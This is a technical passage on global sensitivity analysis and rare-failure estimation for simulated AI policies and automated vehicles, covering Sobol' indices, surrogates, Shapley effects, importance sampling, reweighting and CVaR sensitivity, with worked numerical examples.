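### Estimating the indices from two matrices

When nobody can solve the model by hand, the evaluator samples it. The standard scheme needs two independent random samples of the parameters:

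1. Draw a matrix A with *N* rows and *d* columns. Each row is one complete setting of the parameters.
2. Draw a second matrix B of the same size.
3. For each parameter *i*, make a copy of A and replace its column *i* with column *i* of B. Call the result A_i.
4. Run the model on every row of A, of B and of the *d* mixed matrices.

From the outputs *f*, the two variance terms follow:

V_i ≈ (1/N) × the sum over rows of f(B) × [f(A_i) − f(A)]

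V_Ti ≈ (1/2N) × the sum over rows of [f(A) − f(A_i)]²

Dividing each by the variance of all the outputs from A and B gives S_i and S_Ti. Matching rows of A and A_i differ only in parameter *i*, so any difference in their outputs must come from that parameter, alone or in combination with others. Matching rows of B and A_i share only parameter *i*, so any correlation between their outputs must come from that parameter alone.

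The four cells can serve as a check. Two independent draws of *p* differ half the time, and the difference matters only when the adverse utility is −2.2, which also happens half the time. The average squared difference is therefore (0.0784 − 0.0199)² ÷ 4, and half of that is 0.000428, or 41% of the variance.

The scheme needs *N* + *N* + *dN* = *N*(*d* + 2) evaluations. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), an analysis of wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment, uses *N* = 8,192. Its model is a set of formulas, so the computation takes almost no time. The insurance simulation has seven variable parts, so even *N* = 1,000 would require 9,000 settings, each run with and without insurance. Those 18,000 runs would involve nearly 800 million language-model decisions, compared with about seven million for Morris's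 method.

### Noise from random rollouts

Like Morris's method, the scheme assumes a deterministic simulation, but rollouts are random. Zhu and Sudret (2020) show in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* that, for random simulations, the question "which parameter matters most?" has several meanings, with different answers.

Suppose *Y* is the result of a single rollout, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its variance over the four cells is 0.0240. Differences between the cells account for only 4% of this variance, and chance in the timing of the adverse regime accounts for the rest. The first-order index is 0.009 for *p* and 0.025 for the adverse utility. If *Y* is instead the failure probability at each setting, the indices are 0.21 and 0.59 again. The parameters rank in the same order either way, as Zhu and Sudret prove for averages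 in general, but a reader who saw only the first pair of indices might decide that neither parameter was worth studying. The indices for the failure probability are the ones to report, because a headline estimate is normally a probability or an average.

The evaluator must estimate each of those probabilities from repeated rollouts, which introduces sampling error. With 100 fresh rollouts per setting, this error adds a variance of about 0.000229 to policy B's estimated failure probabilities, slightly more than *p* contributes on its own. The noise inflates every total-effect index, just as it inflates Morris's μ*. The total effect of *p* rises from 0.41 to 0.52, and a parameter with no influence gets a total effect of 0.18. The first-order indices shrink to 0.17 for *p* and 0.48 for the adverse utility. With 10,000 rollouts per setting, the total effect of the parameter with no influence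 falls to 0.002, but an analysis with *N* = 1,000 and two parameters would then require 40 million rollouts.

Common random numbers take less computation, and here too they give a parameter without influence an effect of exactly zero. The two-regime simulation can draw a number between 0 and 1 at each step and start the adverse regime if that number is below *p*. If rollout 57 starts from the same seed at every setting, it gets the same 20 numbers each time, so any difference in its result between settings comes from the parameters.

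The drawback is that the indices now depend on which seeds the evaluator chose. *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) therefore treats the indices as random variables with their own distributions. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, describes a practical version of this approach, in which the evaluator computes the indices once for each seed and looks at the spread. If a parameter ranks first under some seeds and third under others, the ranking is not very reliable.

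Zhu and Sudret also point out that some simulators don't let the user control the random draws. In simulations like the insurance model, where small disturbances spread, controlling the seed achieves little anyway.

### Surrogate models

When thousands of runs are not feasible, analysts run the simulation a modest number of times, fit a fast statistical model (a surrogate) to the results, and compute the indices from the surrogate.

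A team from Coventry University and the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA applied this method to automated driving in *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* (2021). In one of their scenarios, a car with a forward-facing radar comes round a bend and meets the end of a slow-moving traffic jam. The scenario has three parameters: the car's speed, the jam's speed and the width of the radar's field of view. The researchers ran only 100 simulations. They chose the parameter values by Latin hypercube sampling, which here meant dividing each parameter's range into 100 slices and using each slice once. The car crashed in 56% of the simulations.

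They then fitted a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome of an untested combination from the tested ones, giving more weight to those nearby. It also gives each prediction a variance, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. According to the fitted model, the radar's field of view explains 31.2% of the variance in whether the car crashes, the car's own speed 28.9% and the speed of the jam 16.6%. Interactions between pairs explain another 13.8%, and the interaction of all three 9.5%. The direct method with *N* = 1,000 would have taken 5,000 simulations.

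A hundred yes-or-no results are too few to justify giving these figures to three digits. The paper's plot of the first-order indices also ranks the car's speed above the radar, while the percentages rank it below. A safer conclusion is that the car's speed and the radar matter about equally, the speed of the jam matters less, and nearly a quarter of the variance comes from combinations of parameters that changing one at a time could miss.

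Any error in the surrogate passes into the indices, so the surrogate should be tested separately. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) compares three kinds of surrogate by five-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst fits the surrogate to four fifths of the runs, predicts the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been predicted. The best surrogate, a random forest, reached an R² of 0.93, leaving about 7% of the variance in the held-out runs unexplained. An interaction share of two or three per cent from such a surrogate could easily be an artefact. The indices also don't show the direction of an effect. In the rover study, wheel radius had the strongest influence, but only a plot of predicted performance against radius showed that the best radii were about 0.09 to 0.12 metres and that larger wheels did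 worse.

Smooth surrogates fit jumps poorly. Policy B's failure probability jumps from zero to *p* when the adverse utility reaches −2.0, and the type of Gaussian process used in the driving study would approximate the jump with a gradual change unless it had data from runs close to the threshold on both sides.

In *GAS*, Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) built surrogates for whole vehicles, including the neural networks that interpret camera images. One of their vehicles steers itself between two rows of crops, and producing and processing the images takes over 99% of the simulation time. The researchers recorded the network's errors at 121 combinations of heading and position, under varied crops and lighting, and fitted a simple model of those errors. They then replaced the network with this model and approximated the vehicle with a 70-term polynomial. Sobol' indices can be calculated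 from a polynomial by algebra, without further sampling. Over five scenarios, the method was on average 1.4 times as fast as the direct calculation, with an average error of 0.0004 in the indices and a largest error of 0.06.

That saves little, and it loses information about the scenario parameters. Lighting and crop type are absorbed into the error model, so the indices cover the vehicle's own state, such as its heading, but cannot show whether poor light makes the vehicle unsafe. An evaluator who wants to know the effect of a scenario parameter has to keep it as a separate input.

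Polynomial surrogates can also trace a learned policy's behaviour back to its training. *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates* (2025) divides the variance in a policy's choice of actions among the uncertain parts of the reward it was trained on. It also reports 90% intervals for the indices, obtained by resampling the trained models 200 times and refitting the polynomial each time. Few of the driving applications report such intervals, although computing them requires no new simulations.

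### From 940 parameters to 19

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, contributed to the British government's shift towards suppressing the coronavirus in March 2020. It has 940 input parameters, so the two-matrix scheme with *N* = 1,000 would require 942,000 runs. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published an analysis that needed fewer runs. With advice from the model's developers, they first excluded most of the parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the chosen scenarios. They varied 60 in exploratory runs and kept the 19 that affected the output most. For the final analysis, they ran the model 3,000 times in each of two scenarios, using a polynomial surrogate that added detail only along the inputs that proved influential.

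Three of the 19 parameters together explained about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. These were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before patients began to isolate. All 19 first-order indices added up to a little under 80% and about 90% in the two scenarios, so interactions between parameters contributed fairly little.

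Results like this are common, and Razavi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb called the "sparsity of factors", which says that usually only a few inputs have much influence on any given output. Simulations of AI policies with dozens of settings may therefore depend mainly on a few of them. But the figure of 19 depends a good deal on the researchers' judgement. They never varied about 880 of the parameters, and they held others fixed as part of the scenario, including the number of people each patient infects at the start. The recorded British deaths also fell largely outside the range of predictions in both scenarios, so the analysis had divided up the wrong amount of uncertainty.

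### Choosing what to vary in driving tests

When testers search for dangerous situations, every additional parameter enlarges the space they must search, though many of the parameters may hardly affect the danger. Grosse, Molin and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, use sensitivity analysis to choose which parameters to keep. They tried this on a motorway scenario with three search methods that differed in how strongly they concentrated on situations already known to be dangerous. Reducing the uncertainty from the parameters helped some of the methods find critical situations, and the situations remained varied.

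The approach did not help in every case, and it is risky for anyone who goes on to estimate a failure rate. A tester may remove a parameter that has no effect in one part of the space but a large effect in another, like *p* in the four cells. The total-effect index protects against this mistake only if it is computed from a sample that covers both parts.

### The shares depend on the ranges

A Sobol' index describes a model together with the distributions that the analyst put in. Suppose new evidence rules out an adverse utility of −1.9 and the milder of the two values becomes −2.0. Policy B can now fail in all four cells:

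| | Adverse utility −2.0 | Adverse utility −2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0199 |
| *p* = 0.04 | 0.0400 | 0.0784 |

The first-order index of *p* rises from 0.21 to 0.71, and that of the adverse utility falls from 0.59 to 0.21. The interaction shrinks to 0.07. Moving the end of one range by 5% reverses the ranking, although the policy and the rest of the simulation stay the same. A published list of "the most important parameters" is therefore of little use unless it includes the ranges.

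Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, offer a way to check the indices without new runs. Their method finds the small change in the assumed distribution that would alter an index the most, then recalculates all the indices by reweighting the existing results. For example, if *p* = 0.04 has a probability of only 10% in the original four cells, the same four results give first-order indices of 0.24 for *p* and 0.52 for the adverse utility, so the adverse utility still ranks higher. But reweighting works only with values the analyst has already sampled, and the method assumes bounded ranges, so it cannot account for a true value outside them.

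### Correlated parameters and Shapley effects

Razavi and colleagues report that nearly all applications treat the inputs as uncorrelated, and warn that this can bias the results or make them plainly false. Correlation, the tendency of certain input values to occur together in the world, is easy to confuse with interaction, which is a property of the model. In the BMW example, Werling and colleagues found from fleet data that the car blocking the lane was there because traffic in the next lane had backed up. A scenario generator that drew the obstacle and the neighbouring traffic independently would produce many encounters that rarely happen in real traffic.

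Suppose *p* and the adverse utility are correlated in the four cells, perhaps because a badly maintained system breaks down both more often and more seriously. The two matching cells (both values mild or both bad) now have a probability of 0.4 each, and the two mixed cells 0.1 each. The first-order index becomes 0.62 for *p* and 0.80 for the adverse utility. These add up to 1.42, so they no longer divide the variance into separate shares. The total-effect indices are 0.20 and 0.38, lower than the first-order ones, which is impossible with independent inputs. The formulas still have a meaning, since learning *p* would remove 62% of the variance, partly because *p* also provides information about the adverse utility.

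One way to divide the variance is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its members. If the evaluator learns the parameters one at a time, each can be credited with the share of the variance that learning it removes. A parameter's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders. With two parameters, the effect of *p* is the average of 0.62 (if it is learned first) and 0.20 (if it is learned second), which is 0.41. The effect of the adverse utility is 0.59. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that the effects are never negative and always sum to 1. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), when the inputs are independent, each effect is the parameter's own share plus its part of the interactions, with each interaction split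 equally among the parameters involved. In the original four cells, this gives 0.31 for *p* and 0.69 for the adverse utility.

The number of orders grows quickly, to more than 3.6 million for ten parameters, so in practice analysts sample some of them at random. A more basic objection is that a quantity that does not appear in the model can receive credit if it is correlated with one that does, as *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) notes. The paper compares Shapley effects with proportional marginal effects, which divide the credit on a principle other than equal sharing. How serious the objection is depends on the purpose. An evaluator choosing what to measure may find it useful to know that an outside quantity is informative, but the same result would mislead an engineer looking for the cause of a failure.

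### When variance is the wrong quantity

A failure probability far below the mean adds as much to the variance as one equally far above it. Someone who has to approve a system may care only whether the failure probability exceeds a limit. If the limit is 5%, policy B exceeds it in only one of the original four cells, where *p* is 0.04 and the adverse utility is −2.2. Coding each failure probability as 1 if it is over the limit and 0 if not divides the variance equally among *p*, the adverse utility and their interaction. When the output was the failure probability itself, the adverse utility explained nearly three times as much of the variance as *p*.

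Other methods compare whole distributions. The analyst fixes one parameter and measures the distance between the output distributions before and after. Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues, in *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation*, used one such method, PAWN, to look for conditions in which automated cars become unsafe. PAWN measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can detect a change in shape that leaves the variance unchanged. But it does not divide the variation in the output into shares that add up, and it gives no special weight to the worst outcomes.

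Zhu and Sudret give an example in which the parameter that matters depends on the quantity analysed. The output is X₁ + X₂ × Z, where Z is the simulation's internal randomness and all three variables are independent with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. For the average output at each setting, X₁ has an index of 1 and X₂ an index of 0. For the variance of the output at each setting, the indices are reversed. An evaluator who studied only the average would fix X₂ at a constant, even though X₂ controls how far the bad runs stray from the typical one.

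## Sensitivity of rare failures and extreme losses

An evaluator can study failures only if the simulation produces some. Policy A fails in about 8% of its rollouts, so 10,000 rollouts contain about 800 failures. A system that is nearly safe enough to release may fail only once in a million rollouts, so 10,000 rollouts will almost certainly contain no failures.

### The cost of a rare failure

Suppose the true failure probability is *P*. The fraction of *N* rollouts that fail has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/N). To bring this error down to a share *r* of *P*, the evaluator needs:

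N = (1 − P) / (P × r²)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 1,200 rollouts for policy A and 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for engineering simulations, where a single run can take days of computing. Sensitivity analysis repeats the estimate at every setting. The 9,000 settings of a two-matrix analysis with seven parameters, at 100 million rollouts each, would need 900 billion rollouts.

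Better scoring can reduce the number of rollouts needed. The BMW estimate of 5.60 × 10⁻⁵ has a relative error of about 10% after 100,000 rollouts, whereas the formula gives about 1.8 million for that level of error. The simulation scored each rollout by its probability of injury. Drawing at random whether someone was injured and scoring the rollout 0 or 1 would have made the estimate much noisier.

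### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let ρ(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the original scenario generator and g(τ) its probability under the proposal. Each rollout gets a weight, and the weights enter the usual average:

w(τ) = ρ(τ) / g(τ)

P̂ = (1/N) × the sum of F(τᵢ) × w(τᵢ) over all N rollouts

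As before, F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that this estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions approaches the true probability.

If the chance of entering the adverse regime were 0.00000025 per step instead of 0.02, Policy A would fail about once in a million rollouts. The evaluator instead simulates with a chance of 0.25, and 68% of rollouts fail. A failed rollout's weight is 0.00000025 ÷ 0.25, or one in a million, if the adverse regime begins at the first step, and 1.33, 1.78 or 2.37 in a million if it begins at the second, third or fourth. Averaging these weights, with zeros for the rollouts that did not fail, gives the original failure rate of one in a million, and 62 rollouts are enough for a relative error of 10%.

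This example is unusually easy because it is obvious where the failures are. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would then equal *P*, and one rollout would give the exact answer, but *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) points out that constructing it requires knowing *P*. A bad proposal can be worse than none. Owen's lectures, *Monte Carlo* (2018), warn that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce an estimate with infinite variance.

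### Reweighting old rollouts

The same weights can show what would have happened under a different parameter value. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, call this "reverse" importance sampling. The evaluator has rollouts from a simulation with parameter value θ and wants the failure probability at θ′:

P̂(θ′) = (1/N) × the sum of F(τᵢ) × ρ(τᵢ; θ′) / ρ(τᵢ; θ) over all N rollouts

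The policy's action probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each rollout's weight, so they cancel. The evaluator therefore needs only the scenario generator's probabilities and can reweight a language model's rollouts without access to the model's internals.

For policy A, a rollout in which the adverse regime begins at step *k* has the weight (p′/p) × ((1 − p′)/(1 − p))^(k−1). Moving from p = 0.02 to p′ = 0.04 gives:

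| Adverse regime begins at step | Probability at *p* = 0.02 | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 2.000 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | 0.0196 | 1.959 | 0.0384 |
| 3 | 0.0192 | 1.919 | 0.0369 |
| 4 | 0.0188 | 1.880 | 0.0354 |
| Total | 0.0776 | | 0.1507 |

The total of 0.1507 is the exact failure probability at *p* = 0.04. With 10,000 old rollouts, the reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.0052, compared with 0.0036 for 10,000 new ones. The old rollouts therefore give about the same precision as 5,000 new ones, without any further simulation.

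Reweighting also works on an importance sample. In the one-in-a-million example, doubling the chance of the adverse regime nearly doubles the weight of every failing rollout, and the relative error stays at 10%. The same 62 rollouts can therefore be reused for a range of settings.

### Derivatives from the score function

For a very small change in θ, the weight changes at a rate of ∂ log ρ(τ; θ)/∂θ, which statisticians call the score function. This gives the derivative of the failure probability as an average over rollouts that already exist:

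∂P/∂θ = E[F(τ) × ∂ log ρ(τ; θ)/∂θ]

In the two-regime example, the log-probability that the adverse regime begins at step *k* is log p + (k − 1) log(1 − p), so the score is 1/p − (k − 1)/(1 − p). At *p* = 0.02, the scores for the four failing steps are 50, 48.98, 47.96 and 46.94. Multiplying each score by its probability in the table and summing gives 1.000 + 0.960 + 0.921 + 0.884, or 3.76, the same derivative as the exact formula. Multiplying this derivative by 0.02 and dividing by 0.0776 gives the elasticity of 0.97.

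The score function estimates this derivative from 10,000 rollouts with an error of about 3.5%. Comparing 10,000 fresh rollouts at *p* = 0.020 with 10,000 at *p* = 0.021 gives an error of about 100%, or about 16% with common random numbers.

Even with the score function, the estimated derivative is zero if no rollout fails. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) notes that estimating such derivatives still requires importance sampling or a similar method when failures are rare.

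### Effective sample size

The further θ′ lies from θ, the more the estimate depends on a few rollouts with large weights. The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size:

ESS = (the sum of the weights)² / (the sum of the squared weights)

It approximates how many ordinary rollouts at the new setting would be as informative as the reweighted ones. For 10,000 rollouts of the two-regime example at *p* = 0.02, the typical values are:

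| New value of *p* | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,070 |
| 0.04 | 8,050 |
| 0.10 | 3,520 |
| 0.25 | 1,360 |
| 0.50 | 600 |

Long rollouts make the problem much worse. Suppose a fault can occur independently at every step, and the evaluator again raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.04. The effective sample size of 10,000 rollouts is about 6,700 if each has 20 steps, but about 180 if each has 200. With 1,000 steps, a typical rollout at the new setting has 40 faults, and fewer than one old rollout in 10,000 has that many. This matters for software agents, whose sessions can include hundreds of tool calls. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses long rollouts by letting the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation, and reports more accurate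 estimates than standard methods on four test systems.

An estimate can be poor even when its effective sample size is high. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the formula uses only the weights, not the quantity being estimated. If the evaluator leaves the parameter unchanged, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 10,000, even if none of the rollouts failed. The formula also never gives a value below 1, so it cannot reveal infinite variance.

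A simple improvement is to apply the effective sample size formula only to the rollouts that fail. When the rollouts are reweighted to *p* = 0.04, the roughly 776 failures among 10,000 have almost equal weights, so the effective number of failures is also about 776. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also checks the largest weights by fitting a curve to them and estimating its shape parameter, k̂, which is larger when extreme weights are more common. When k̂ is above 0.5, the ordinary effective sample size becomes highly unreliable, and above about 0.7 so does the paper's smoothed version.

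### Rescoring, reweighting and running again

Some parameters need even less work than reweighting. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, distinguish parameters that affect only the payoff from those that affect the distribution of events. Adding parameters that make new events possible gives three cases:

| Change to the simulation | Effect on the old rollouts | What the evaluator must do |
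|---|---|---|
| Utility per adverse step, one-time penalty or failure cutoff | Same events, different totals | Rescore |
| Chance of entering the adverse regime | Same events, different probabilities | Reweight |
| Number of steps raised from 20 to 30, or a fixed braking delay made longer | New events | Run again |

Changing the adverse utility from −2.0 to −2.2 raises policy A's failure probability to 0.0961. The evaluator can calculate this by adding up the utilities in each existing rollout again, because neither policy reacts to its utility. A policy that became cautious after heavy losses would behave differently under the new values, so the evaluator would have to run it again.

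Evaluators can rescore rollouts later only if they saved them in enough detail. *The Simulator* (2016), which describes a software package for statistical simulations, recommends storing outputs at several stages so that users can change the evaluation without starting over. For an AI policy, that means saving whole trajectories and the probabilities of the random draws, not just a list of passes and failures.

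An evaluator can also make some constants reweightable by varying them across rollouts from the start. For example, if each rollout draws its braking delay from a range of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the evaluator can later reweight the rollouts to any distribution within that range, whereas rollouts that all use a delay of 0.3 seconds provide no information about a delay of 0.4 seconds.

### Measures for the failure region

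Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish target sensitivity analysis from conditional sensitivity analysis. The first studies which inputs affect whether a failure occurs, and the second studies which inputs affect the outcome when one does. For example, fog might affect whether a car hits an obstacle but not the speed of the impact, so it would matter only in the target analysis.

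The oldest target method compares the inputs of failing runs with those of the other runs. It dates from 1980, when Spear and Hornberger measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The four equally likely combinations used for the variance shares set *p* to 0.01 or 0.04 and the adverse utility to −1.9 or −2.2. Under policy B, 20% of failing rollouts have the lower *p*, compared with 51% of the others, a gap of 0.31. None of the failing rollouts have the milder adverse utility, compared with 51% of the others, a gap of 0.51.

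Variance shares for the event of failure follow from the same comparison. Monteiro and colleagues use a formula that requires only the failure probability and the distribution of each input among failures:

S_i = P/(1 − P) × Var(probability of X_i among failures / original probability of X_i)

For *p*, the ratio is 0.40 at the lower value and 1.60 at the higher one, with a variance of 0.354. The overall failure probability P is 0.0246, so multiplying the variance by P/(1 − P) gives an index of 0.009. The adverse utility has ratios of 0 and 2 and an index of 0.025. Treating each rollout as a 0 or a 1 gave the same indices. They are small because of the factor P/(1 − P), which shrinks further as failures become rarer. The gaps of 0.31 and 0.51 do not automatically shrink in this way, but as Raguet and Marrel note, they give little information about interactions.

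Lemaître and colleagues compared variance shares with reweighting on a test function with three inputs, in which 614 of 100,000 runs failed. The total-effect indices were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93, which shows only that all three inputs matter in combination. Reweighting also showed whether shifting an input made failures more or less common. Raising the mean of the first input eliminated nearly all failures, while a large shift in the third input's mean, either up or down, made failures about 11 times as common.

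The largest upward shift of the first input made the estimated failure probability hundreds of billions of times smaller. That estimate rests mainly on the few failures with the highest values of the input, and it assumes that no failures lie beyond them. The direction of the change is credible, but its size is not very reliable.

### Sensitivity of the worst losses

The probability of failure does not reflect how bad the failures are, so an evaluator may want the sensitivity of CVaR too. For policy A, the average loss in the worst 5% of rollouts is exactly 47.41. (Duffey's estimate is 47.443. His written formula would also count every rollout tied at the threshold, which here means 5.9% of them, and would give 46.84.)

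Tamar and colleagues derive a score-function formula for CVaR. For losses, with *q* as the threshold of the worst fraction α, it becomes:

∂CVaR/∂θ = (1/α) × E[score × (L − q), counting only rollouts with L ≥ q]

In the example, *q* is 43.6, the loss when the adverse regime begins at the third step. Only starts at the first and second steps give larger losses, 50 and 46.8. The derivative with respect to *p* is therefore (1.00 × 6.4 + 0.96 × 3.2) ÷ 0.05, or about 189, so raising *p* by 0.001 adds about 0.19 to the CVaR. Their proof assumes continuous losses, but the formula holds here because a small change in *p* doesn't change the threshold.

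When *p* rises, bad runs become more frequent, but CVaR still averages only the worst 5%, so each additional bad run pushes out a run near the threshold. Subtracting *q* accounts for this. Applying the ordinary score-function formula to the worst 5% of rollouts without subtracting *q* gives about 2,330, which is twelve times too large. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving out *q* can be arbitrarily large.

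Failure probability and CVaR can rank the same parameters in opposite orders:

| Elasticity for policy A | Failure probability | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the adverse regime, *p* | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Loss per adverse step | 0 | 0.81 |

The same pattern holds for larger changes. Doubling *p* raises the CVaR only from 47.4 to 49.4, while making each adverse step 10% worse raises it to 51.3. A team that wanted to reduce the worst losses but looked only at the failure probability would study the wrong parameter.

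CVaR estimates become noisier as the tail fraction α gets smaller. Of 10,000 rollouts, 500 are in the worst 5% but only ten are in the worst 0.1%. *Risk-averse design optimization with CVaR constraints via multifidelity tail-region correction* (2026) treats the shortage of tail samples as a central difficulty, because a designer has to estimate the tail again for each candidate design.

*Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (Pesenti, 2021) starts from the output instead. The analyst specifies a worse CVaR, say 10% higher, and the method finds the distribution of outcomes closest to the original that has this CVaR. It then uses the existing simulation runs to calculate how the inputs would have to shift. This suits an evaluator who has a risk limit and wants to know which scenario conditions would breach it.

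### Searching for failures and estimating their probability

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates falsification, or finding any disturbance that makes a system fail, from estimating how likely failure is. Most of the 32 driving-test projects in the survey by Zhong and colleagues are searches for more crashes, worse crashes or a first crash.

Reporting the success rate of a search as a risk can overstate the risk. In the one-in-a-million example, 68% of the rollouts from the proposal failed, so an evaluator who left out the weights would overstate the risk by a factor of about 680,000.

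A search can still contribute to an estimate if the evaluator knows how likely the search was to sample each situation. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate to guide a search towards failures, then reweights the results by how likely each situation is in operation. When the weights are unavailable, Duffey treats the unweighted failure rate as a conservative upper bound. This bound is reliable only if the search oversamples failures overall. A search that concentrates on fast traffic may undersample failures in fog, which could make its failure rate too low.

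*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of all possible driving scenarios that are dangerous, without weighting them by probability, because data on how often each one occurs are expensive and incomplete. By an analogous count, policy A fails in 4 of its 21 possible histories, or 19%, although those histories have a combined probability of only 7.8%. Policy B fails in one of 21. The count ranks the two policies correctly, and Zhou and colleagues argue that the two kinds of measure generally give the same ranking for very safe vehicles. But the share of dangerous scenarios is not a crash rate, and it depends on how the scenarios are divided.

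### From sensitivity results to safety work at BMW

The BMW framework uses global analysis to find the source of a risk and local analysis to adjust the remedy. In the scenario with a partially blocked lane, the plots suggested that the car's speed was the source. Werling and colleagues decided against removing the sensor filtering, which caused most of the reaction delay, because that would have led to more false braking. They also rejected a lower speed limit for the whole system because it would have made the system unavailable too often.

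The engineers instead limited the car's speed relative to the next lane. They used the derivative of the risk with respect to this limit to choose a value that met the risk budget while keeping the system available. Local analysis suits this step because the engineers choose the limit, so it has no uncertainty of its own.

Werling and colleagues also use sensitivity analysis to decide which pessimistic assumptions to refine. They start with simple ones, find those that contribute most to the estimated risk, and replace only those with more detailed models based on data. This saves work, though they warn that a pessimistic assumption does not always produce a pessimistic result.

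The engineers also weight each sensitivity by the risk of its scenario, since a 10% reduction in the most dangerous scenario may prevent more harm than a 90% reduction in a harmless one. They have to consider the scenarios together because improvements in one can increase the risk in another. For example, earlier emergency braking can cause more false alarms. Simulations that run the car's actual software are slow, so the engineers call for importance sampling or similar methods.

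### Failures that no rollout reached

Reweighting can change how much an observed failure counts, but it cannot add a failure that no rollout contains. *A Direct Importance Sampling-based Framework for Rare Event Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) states the formal condition that the sampling distribution must give some probability to every failure that is possible under the target distribution. In practice, a very small probability is almost as bad as zero, because the rollouts are still likely to miss the failure.

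Suppose a type of failure occurs in one rollout in 100,000 at the old setting but in 5% of rollouts at the new one. A sample of 10,000 old rollouts has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, in which case the reweighted estimate misses it. If the sample contains one, that rollout has a weight of 5,000 and adds 50 percentage points to the estimated failure probability. Almost every estimate is therefore far from the true value, even though the estimator is unbiased.

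The effective sample size would be misleadingly high in samples that miss the failure, because the remaining weights are nearly equal. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1, but here it would be about 0.95 because the sample does not cover 5% of the new distribution. It does not show whether the missing part is dangerous. Many programs divide the weights by their sum, which removes this check.

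Adaptive importance sampling can also miss failures by concentrating on the first dangerous region it finds. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes proposals that collapse onto the same region, which the effective sample size does not reveal, and introduces a count of how many proposals are distinct. If the count is low, the evaluator can spread the proposals out again, but a high count does not guarantee that they cover every failure. Some new rollouts should therefore come from the edges of the parameter ranges, including areas where the existing estimate gives no reason to expect failures.

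## Assumptions that no parameter represents

Importance sampling can find rare failures faster, but only failures the simulation can produce. Which failures it can produce depends partly on structural assumptions, such as which variables exist, how they combine and how other agents respond. The shares of variance in a sensitivity analysis add up to 1 even when the list of parameters is incomplete, so the total does not reveal omissions.

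In Duffey's two-regime example, the adverse regime never ends. If it instead had a 10% chance of ending at each step, policy B's failure probability would fall from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.9¹⁹, or 0.0027, because B fails only if all 20 steps are adverse. The example also gives both policies the same *p*, which assumes that acting aggressively does not make the adverse regime more likely. Doubling *p* for policy A alone would nearly double its failure probability and reduce its expected utility from 8.8 to −2.7, far below B's. Even a flawless analysis of the original parameters would reveal neither effect. An evaluator can turn these assumptions into parameters (a chance of recovery, a separate *p* for each policy) only after noticing them.

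### Recorded traffic and its simplified versions

Describing a traffic scenario with a few numbers involves structural assumptions. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured the effect of these assumptions by simulating recorded scenarios twice, once with the recorded movements and once with simplified ones.

The recordings came from drone videos of German motorways. The researchers selected 362 cut-ins, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane close ahead, and 819 cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one. They also selected 482 events in which the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so the researchers ran each scenario at ten initial time gaps, from 2.0 down to 0.2 seconds.

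Four models of a driver took turns controlling the following car. Two of them react when the time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles keep their speed and course) falls below a threshold. The first, Reg157, brakes after 0.35 seconds, and the second, the "careful and competent" driver, after 0.6 seconds but harder. The other two, Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) and the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), monitor safety distances and react earlier. With the recorded movements, the numbers of collisions were:

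| Scenario | Runs | Reg157 | Careful and competent | RSS | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 3,620 | 349 | 538 | 266 | 387 |
| Cut-out | 8,190 | 195 | 65 | 21 | 23 |
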